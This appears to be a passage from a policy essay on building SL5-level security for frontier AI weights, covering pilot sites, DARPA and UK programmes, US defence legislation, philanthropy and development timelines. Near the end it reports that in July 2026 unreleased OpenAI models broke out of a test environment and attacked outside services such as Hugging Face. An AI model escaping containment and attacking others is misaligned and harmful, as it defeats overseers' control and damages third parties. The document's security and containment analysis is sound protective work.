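The first sites would be small and would run finished models without training new ones. They would test individual components and host sensitive government work. In an emergency, they could also house a model found after training to need SL5 protection. This last use is the least convincing, because an attacker could have copied the model during the months it spent on less secure machines.

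If the pilots succeeded, the government would build and own full-scale sites, and run them with private partners as it runs the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars. Most of that would probably go on computers and power, since Anthropic plans to invest $50 billion in American data centres that are not SL5 sites. The research would cost far less than building the sites.

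### Could a pilot start now?

The pilots may need less new technology than the rest of the plan. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts that exchange data through data diodes, using formally verified protocols. According to RAND, proven technology is enough to build such a facility today.

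The new proposal is compatible with RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was not yet possible, because it covers a much narrower case. The facility would have few outside connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. Fixed software would also make composition attacks easier to prevent, as in Ascend-CC. RAND recommends such facilities for national security and emergency response, and accepts that their restrictions rule out most other uses.

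Using proven parts also doesn't prove that the whole system is secure. A data diode may have reached level 9 while the data centre around it has not been built. RAND calls for detailed design and prototyping next. A prototype using today's accelerators would still hold unencrypted weights in their memory, so its security would depend heavily on the building and the people inside it. I would therefore treat the claim as a good reason to fund a pilot, but I would not accept that a pilot meets SL5 until skilled attackers had tested it.

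### What DARPA's money has produced

DARPA has funded secure computing for decades, and several of its programmes cover parts of what SL5 needs.

| Programme | Launched | Aim | Relevance to SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS | 2012 | Software for drones and vehicles with proofs of key properties | Verified software for hosts and gateways |
| SSITH | 2017 | Processors that block whole classes of attack | Safer hosts and control processors |
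| GAPS | 2019 | Hardware that physically separates data of different sensitivity | Controlled links out of a Weight Enclave |
| PROVERS | 2023 | Formal verification for ordinary engineers | Verified firmware and security chips |
| TRACTOR | 2024 | Automatic translation of C code into Rust | Fewer memory errors in host software |

HACMS gave the best demonstration. Researchers put the seL4 kernel on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and gave professional hackers full control of one compartment of its computer. The hackers could not get from there to the software that flew the aircraft.

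SSITH had a budget of about $50 million and supported CHERI, among other designs. In 2020 DARPA invited outsiders to attack the new processors. More than 580 researchers spent about 13,000 hours on them and found ten flaws. This is an encouraging result for a research prototype, but it is weak evidence about security against OC5, because a team of 1,000 people could put in 13,000 hours in less than two working days.

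No major maker of server processors has adopted an SSITH design, and CHERI has so far reached only a microcontroller. DARPA pays companies and universities to show that an idea works, and usually leaves the military or the market to buy the result. This works better for drones, which the Pentagon buys anyway, than for accelerators, where the Pentagon is a small customer compared with cloud companies.

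Nevo proposes expanding TRACTOR and creating a formal verification programme for frontier AI. The case for new money is stronger for hardware. AI agents can already write long proofs and translate code, so laboratories can do some of the software work themselves, but they cannot add a memory-encryption circuit to someone else's chip. Ten hardware programmes the size of SSITH would cost $500 million, or 1 per cent of Anthropic's data-centre investment.

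### Britain's bet on CHERI

Britain went further than DARPA and paid for a chip, Arm's Morello. Its Digital Security by Design programme, which began in 2019, combined £70 million of public money with a planned £117 million from industry. The programme lent Morello boards to companies and universities so that they could port their own software.

The money broke the deadlock between chip makers and software companies, but it did not create buyers for a server version. A similar programme for accelerators would need at least one laboratory or government to commit to buying the chip if it met the specification.

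Britain's two newer funders concentrate on how AI systems behave rather than on protecting their weights. ARIA, a government agency modelled partly on DARPA, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which develops mathematical guarantees about AI systems' behaviour. The programme's tools could also help to verify security hardware. The UK AI Security Institute is best known for testing frontier models, and its £15 million Alignment Project, launched in 2025, funds research on how models behave.

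### Plans, laws and money in the United States

In American defence spending, an authorisation act permits programmes and sets policy. A separate appropriations act supplies the money, which a White House plan cannot do, and the Pentagon then commits it through contracts.

| Measure | Date | Status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Plan | Calls for standards for high-security AI data centres |
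| Defence act for 2026 | December 2025 | Law | Orders security requirements and guidance for AI |
| NIST's draft on AI data centres | July 2026 | Draft guidance | Analyses threats and gaps |
| Defence bill for 2027 | December 2026 | Bill | Proposes a pilot of data-security software |
| Defence spending bill for 2027 | November 2026 | Committee draft | No money until Congress passes it |
| GUARD | 2025 | Budgeted project | $4.8 million for a secure GPU module for use in the field |

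The AI Action Plan says that data centres handling the government's most sensitive AI work must withstand attacks by the most capable states. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* presents the agency's July 2026 workshop as part of the response. CAISI outlined a framework for a security standard at the workshop, according to the agenda.

A few days later NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which uses the security of scientific supercomputers as a starting point for identifying security gaps in AI facilities. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal briefing, describes the draft's recommendations as basic. They may help an ordinary data centre more than an SL5 one.

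The 2026 defence act went further by creating legal duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes several that bear on SL5:

- Section 1513 tells the Pentagon to write physical and cyber security requirements for the AI systems it buys.
- Section 1534 creates a task force on isolated computing environments for AI experiments and training.
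- Section 6601 tells the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states.

The Congressional Research Service gives no sums for any of them. Section 1513 could still matter a great deal because, as Lawfare points out, its requirements will enter all relevant procurement contracts. But Microsoft's TPM requirement worked because PC makers needed Windows, whereas an AI company might give up a Pentagon contract rather than redesign its data centres. The Pentagon could also set requirements that today's products already meet.

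The 2027 bill adds little. Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the version printed on December 8, would provide for a pilot of "automated data security posture management" for AI systems. Such software finds where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who can access it. It could reveal a forgotten copy of the weights, but it would not protect the copy in an accelerator's memory.

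The same part of the bill would help DARPA recruit scientists and order a study of the Pentagon's semiconductor needs. No section title in that part mentions an SL5 data centre, nor does any in the research part of the June version, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). A smaller project could still appear under a less obvious name in the final bill's funding tables or intelligence division.

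Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina wanted much more. He offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would require the Pentagon to prepare strategies to protect advanced models' weights from nation-states and to assess a centralised, highly secure project of its own to build artificial general intelligence. The December bill has no section with the proposed title where Harrigan wanted to insert it.

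Even a generous authorisation would need an appropriation. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the Pentagon's spending bill on November 15, six weeks into the financial year it covers.

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory, for AI data centres that private companies would develop. RAND's *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025) had responded to the department's earlier request for information, which dealt largely with energy supply and how to invite bids. Sites with existing guards and cleared staff would suit one of Nevo's pilots, but building on federal land does not bring a data centre closer to SL5 unless somebody pays for the security.

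### What philanthropy pays for

Philanthropy has paid for much of the public thinking about SL5. RAND funded its design for secure inference sites from its operating income and donors' gifts and grants. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest known supporters of RAND's AI work and gave it more than $15 million in 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, invited proposals for flexHEG hardware in 2024.

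The SL5 Task Force began as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The task force's outline names its team but not its funders. The group plans to propose joint research with agencies such as DARPA. Like Nevo, it wants laboratories to have SL5 available before they need it. Thiergart and colleagues aim for laboratories to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

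Work on the Task Force's planned prototype has started. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of the engineer who leads the data-centre project, the team is working on mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories.

Another group, Intelligence Security Lab, is developing highly secure clusters, according to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*. The post, a recruitment notice for people who might lead new projects, asks for experience building SL5 environments. Very few people can have that experience because no complete SL5 environment exists, so a lack of staff may limit these groups as much as a lack of money.

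Foundations could afford a small pilot, since a rack of 72 accelerators costs several million dollars and could run a two-terabyte model. Foundations could also pay for an open design of Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor. But a leading-edge accelerator costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a foundation has no orders to offer NVIDIA. Philanthropic money is therefore best spent on specifications, small components and prototypes that a government or laboratory could later adopt.

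### Technology the government may keep secret

Nevo wants agencies to license or release their anti-tamper technology, but the agencies have a serious reason to keep it secret. The same methods may protect weapons that an enemy could capture, and if they were used in a commercial product, that enemy could buy copies and practise defeating them.

This objection is strongest for circuits inside the accelerator. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced accelerators, and vendors sell them around the world, so a secret method would not stay secret for long. The objection is weaker for an enclosure that a cleared American company fits around a rack in a guarded building. The government could reserve its secret methods for sites like that and pay for open research on any protection that has to be built into the chip.

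Agencies can also help without revealing how their devices work. At Nevo's test sites, government specialists could attack a laboratory's enclosure and report whether it held. But a designer who learns only that a seal failed does not know what to change. Nevo proposes speeding up security clearances so that key staff could hear the details. Those staff still could not share them with uncleared colleagues or include them in a public standard, which would slow the work and might limit it to a few companies.

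### Who would control the models

A government that owned the only SL5 data centre could decide whose models got protection and who could use them. Harrigan's amendment shows that at least one legislator has considered going further by putting development itself under the Pentagon.

Part of Nevo's answer is that companies could use the same tools in their own buildings. The national laboratories are a less reassuring model, because the Energy Department sets their budgets and missions even though private contractors run most of them. Splitting the decryption key between an AI company and the government would stop either from loading the model alone, but once the weights were in the accelerators, whoever controlled the building could try to extract them. The hardware that still has to be developed would protect the company from the government as well as from foreign spies. A company that moved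 into a government building before that hardware existed would have to trust the government not to extract the weights.

rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* would leave ownership with companies. The government would speed up permits for clusters of at least five gigawatts and help to finance their power plants, and in return the companies would commit to security against states. All the companies in a zone would face the same obligations, so none would fall behind its neighbours by meeting them. This seems a better way to pay for large commercial sites than public ownership. It would do less for the first pilot, which needs a customer willing to accept an awkward and unproven system.

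Laboratories may also hesitate to let intelligence agencies test their security. Nevo's quarterly exercises would include physical break-ins and attacks using unpublished software flaws and employees' credentials, and would give the testers detailed knowledge of each laboratory's weaknesses. Companies with foreign customers would have to explain why an American spy agency had that knowledge. A civilian body such as CAISI could hold the contract and the findings, though it would still have to borrow many of the testers.

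The usual reply is that companies cannot manage alone. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that companies lack the government's tools and authority. It recommends designating AI a critical infrastructure sector with a lead agency, and giving companies classified briefings about attacks. In August 2026, ARI (2026) was still calling for that designation, along with more research on infrastructure security.

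The SL5 Task Force's doubts about private vetting support the same conclusion. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that adequate vetting may require classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or a new law. The 2015 law on voluntary sharing of cyber threat information, one existing legal basis for cooperation, expired on January 30, 2026, and Congress was still considering in April whether to renew it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

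## When the work has to start

Laboratories and governments could put off paying for SL5 if they could build it within a few months of needing it. Advocates of an early start argue that they cannot:

1. A laboratory may need SL5 by some date that nobody can predict precisely.
2. The slowest parts of SL5 take years to develop.
3. Nobody can add some of those parts afterwards. Designers have to include a chip's security features before tape-out, and builders have to put in the shielding as they construct the rooms.
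4. Work on those parts must therefore start before anyone is certain of the need.

The conclusion also depends on cost. Suppose a laboratory waits two years for better evidence, and the need then arises before the hardware is ready. The wait has added two years of exposure. If better hardware is worth $1 billion a year, the rough figure for Anthropic used earlier, the delay costs $2 billion. A research effort of $500 million, or ten hardware programmes the size of DARPA's SSITH, is then worth starting now if the chance of this outcome is above

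$500 million ÷ $2 billion = 25 per cent.

Counting the harm to other laboratories and the public would lower that threshold. Adding a chip vendor's premium to the cost would raise it.

### Why advocates ask for an option

Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. They do not ask anyone to work under SL5 conditions today. In the plan for a national sprint published by IFP, Nevo writes that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. The government could later require companies to use the tools, reward companies that do, or let companies decide for themselves.

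An option also postpones the most unpopular measures. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that dividing staff into sealed compartments, as secret government programmes do, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Few engineers at frontier AI companies would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

A laboratory that wants the option of activating SL5 later must still prepare in advance. Six months may be enough to change how people work, but not to replace a fleet of accelerators. The laboratory must already own suitable chips, have rooms built to the standard and employ enough vetted staff. It must also inspect everything it installed under looser rules, because activating SL5 does not remove an intruder who got in earlier.

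The laboratory also has to decide to switch at least six months ahead. That is a long time if AI starts to improve itself quickly. According to a 2026 IFP report on automated AI research, AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months, so they would more than double during the switch.

### Counting back from January 2029

Suppose a laboratory wants SL5 running in January 2029. With six months for activation, everything else has to be ready by July 2028.

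NVIDIA's H100 is the best-documented precedent for how long the chip will take to develop. Its research, design and manufacture took roughly three and a half years, and the firmware, drivers and attestation software for protected eight-GPU servers took another two and a half. Nobody has built a complete SL5 site, so the construction time is unknown.

| Step | Time | One after another | Overlapped |
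|---|---|---|---|
| Research, design and manufacture of the accelerator | 3.5 years | July 2022 to January 2026 | January 2025 to July 2028 |
| Firmware, drivers and attestation software | 2.5 years | January 2026 to July 2028 | January 2026 to July 2028 |
| Building | Unknown | Would move the start to before July 2022 | Any start that allows completion by July 2028 |
| Activation | 6 months | July 2028 to January 2029 | July 2028 to January 2029 |

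Both starting dates have passed. The overlapped schedule already assumes that engineers write the software while others design the chip, as Microsoft did when it tested SGX in emulation.

At the H100's pace, a vendor that started in January 2027 would finish in July 2030 if it overlapped the work, and in January 2033 if it did not. Activation would add six months to each date.

The comparison may be too pessimistic, because NVIDIA no longer has to invent confidential computing, or too optimistic, because SL5 requires much more than the H100 offered, including memory isolation that does not depend on the host. A chip that goes on sale by mid-2028 is probably already in design. The January 2029 target therefore depends on vendors having already begun this work privately or being able to add features late, as NVIDIA's engineers did with the H100.

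The accelerator determines the length of both schedules unless the building takes longer, which could happen if the site needs new power lines. IFP's 2026 report cites an Energy Department review that found new transmission projects take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. A line begun in January 2027 would be ready in about 2037. Permits could also delay the building, since New York has paused them for new hyperscale data centres and 14 states are considering moratoria. A laboratory would do better to add SL5 rooms to a site that already has power and permits.

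### Where the published estimates come from

Published figures for the time needed to reach SL5 range from about two to five years, but they are not independent measurements. In 2024 RAND wrote that developing and deploying the critical measures might take "significant time (e.g., five years)", but it showed no calculation behind that example.

Ladish gives the same figure in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ladish, who runs the AI research group Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, takes the figure from RAND. He does not claim to know whether it is right, and he hopes somebody will prove it too long.

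The shorter figures are goals. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said the Task Force aimed to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years, but that the work needed to happen in one to two years and was probably about three years late. Nevo's two to three years is the length of a proposed government programme, and much of the construction would remain to be done when it ended.

The goals are also for an easier task. RAND was writing about models that interact with the internet, whereas MATS describes the Task Force's aim as SL5 for laboratories' core internal operations. This could explain some of the difference between three years and five.

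A five-year effort begun in 2024, when RAND's report came out, would end in 2029, but there is little public sign that work on the hardware started then. Other parts of SL5 may be slow too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that some measures for protecting research secrets might take years of preparation and need government support.

### When the need might come

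In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, the kind of system that the Task Force most wants SL5 to protect. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI will automate more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

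The table compares these dates with SL5 projects that start in January 2027 and take three or five years.

| Date of need | SL5 ready in January 2030 | SL5 ready in January 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | 22 months late | 46 months late |
| January 2032 (METR's forecast) | 2 years early | On time |
| January 2040 (Erdil's median) | 10 years early | 8 years early |

The forecasts describe different events. OpenAI's date is the company's goal for an automated researcher, which might still be far from replacing a whole laboratory. Erdil's date is for full automation, but a model could need SL5 protection years before that, for example if it were exceptionally good at breaking into computers. Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. A forecast with a late median date can therefore still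 include a serious risk that SL5 protection will be needed early.

Starting work on a new accelerator now makes the most difference if the need for it arises in the first half of the 2030s. If the need comes in 2028, the chip will almost certainly be late, though starting earlier would still shorten the time the weights are exposed. If it comes in 2040, designers can wait several years and learn from the generations of chips released in the meantime.

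### Whether AI changes the schedule

With AI's help, an accelerator project might move faster than the H100 did, but AI cannot shorten every stage equally. Suppose that half of the accelerator's 42 months is design work, and that AI makes this half five times faster. The total falls to

21 + 21 ÷ 5 ≈ 25 months.

Even if design took no time, manufacture, physical testing and negotiation would still take 21 months. A project begun in January 2027 would finish in October 2028, three months too late for the schedule above.

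AI also helps attackers. Nevo expects them to benefit first, because they can try a new tool on existing flaws immediately, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and install it on critical systems. In May 2025 Thiergart pointed to an early example, in which somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. If cyber capabilities kept doubling every five months, they would grow about 32-fold between December 2026 and January 2029. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so theft would not become 32 times as likely.

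The balance is different for hardware. A vendor cannot patch a flaw in the circuits of 100,000 chips, but attackers can start searching for one as soon as they get hold of a chip. However, a cable that carries only 13 kilobits per second is just as slow for an attacker with excellent AI. Progress in AI therefore strengthens the case for simple physical limits and for checking complicated chips thoroughly before manufacture.

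AI could also make this protection necessary sooner. If it gives smaller states some of the expertise that defines an OC5 operation, more countries will be able to attempt one.

### The risk of designing for the wrong chips

Accelerators change nearly every year, and laboratories use several kinds. An enclosure designed for today's racks might not fit the racks of 2031 or remove enough heat from them. A signature scheme fixed in hardware could also become unsafe.

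Requirements are likely to last longer than designs. The Task Force's draft requirement for encrypted links between accelerators, for example, covers NVIDIA's NVLink, the rival UALink standard and custom links. Designers could also reuse a memory-encryption block or a verified root of trust in the next hardware generation by changing its speed and connections. Early funding is therefore safest when spent on specifications and reusable blocks, and most likely to be wasted on a finished enclosure for one product.

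A building's design is also less permanent than the third premise suggests. Nevo's proposed feasibility study would examine whether existing facilities could be converted. Thiergart and colleagues describe shielded racks that can add protection inside a shielded building, though not as a substitute for shielding the building itself. Converting a working data centre would probably still cost more than building the rooms correctly at the start, and the laboratory would have to move its computing elsewhere during the work.

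### If the need comes first

In a 2024 report, RAND listed urgent measures, most of which it considered feasible within about a year. They include keeping the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, running insider-threat programmes, and hiring outside teams to simulate realistic attacks. More than two years later, security reviews reportedly still place OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. Long lead times cannot fully explain why the two companies are not further along.

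These measures would make an OC5 operation more expensive and easier to detect, but they would not stop it. They work only if the laboratory defends every route to the weights. RAND warns, for instance, that extra protection against unauthorised code does not make up for weak protection against spies or physical access. A laboratory with limited time should therefore bring its weakest defences up to a reasonable standard before perfecting its strongest.

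RAND advises finishing each security level before investing in the next, unless an organisation needs several levels within a few years. In that case, the organisation should identify the advanced measures that take longest and start them in parallel.

The most useful emergency measure may be one of the pilot sites that Nevo and RAND propose for running finished models. According to IFP's 2026 report, RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277 million to $345 million.

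Such a site would be valuable even if no spy tried to steal the weights. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. IFP suggests testing future models inside a secure cluster, where they would be less likely to escape.

If the site were too small for all the planned work, the laboratory could run fewer copies of the model or withhold it from customers. That would be costly, but it would need no new hardware.

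### What to start now

The work differs in how much it depends on a particular forecast.

| Work | Time or cost | When it pays off |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, realistic attack tests | Mostly within a year | Under every forecast |
| Physical limits on outgoing data | Simple hardware, difficult choice of limit | Under every forecast |
| Pilot site for running models | $37 million to $50 million | Under every forecast |
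| Shared chip specification and verified roots of trust | Small teams | Under every forecast except the earliest, at little cost if wrong |
| SL5 rooms in data centres now being planned | Extra construction cost | If the need comes during the building's life |
| Accelerator with all SL5 features | 3.5 to 6 years at the H100's pace | Mainly if the need comes in the 2030s |
| Full-scale SL5 data centre | Tens of billions of dollars | Mainly if the need comes in the early 2030s |
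| Moving all frontier research into isolation today | Immediate loss of productivity | If the need comes by about 2028 |

The full-scale data centre is the riskiest investment. It would not be finished if it were needed in 2028, and its computers would be long out of date if it were not needed until 2040. Governments could reduce the risk by preparing the site and its power supply first and buying the accelerators later.

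Funders can also pay for a new accelerator in stages. Designing the circuits for memory encryption and isolation costs far less than ordering the chips, and the vendor does not have to decide whether to include the circuits until tape-out. If a laboratory paid for the design in 2027, that decision could be based on another year or more of evidence about how quickly AI was automating AI research.
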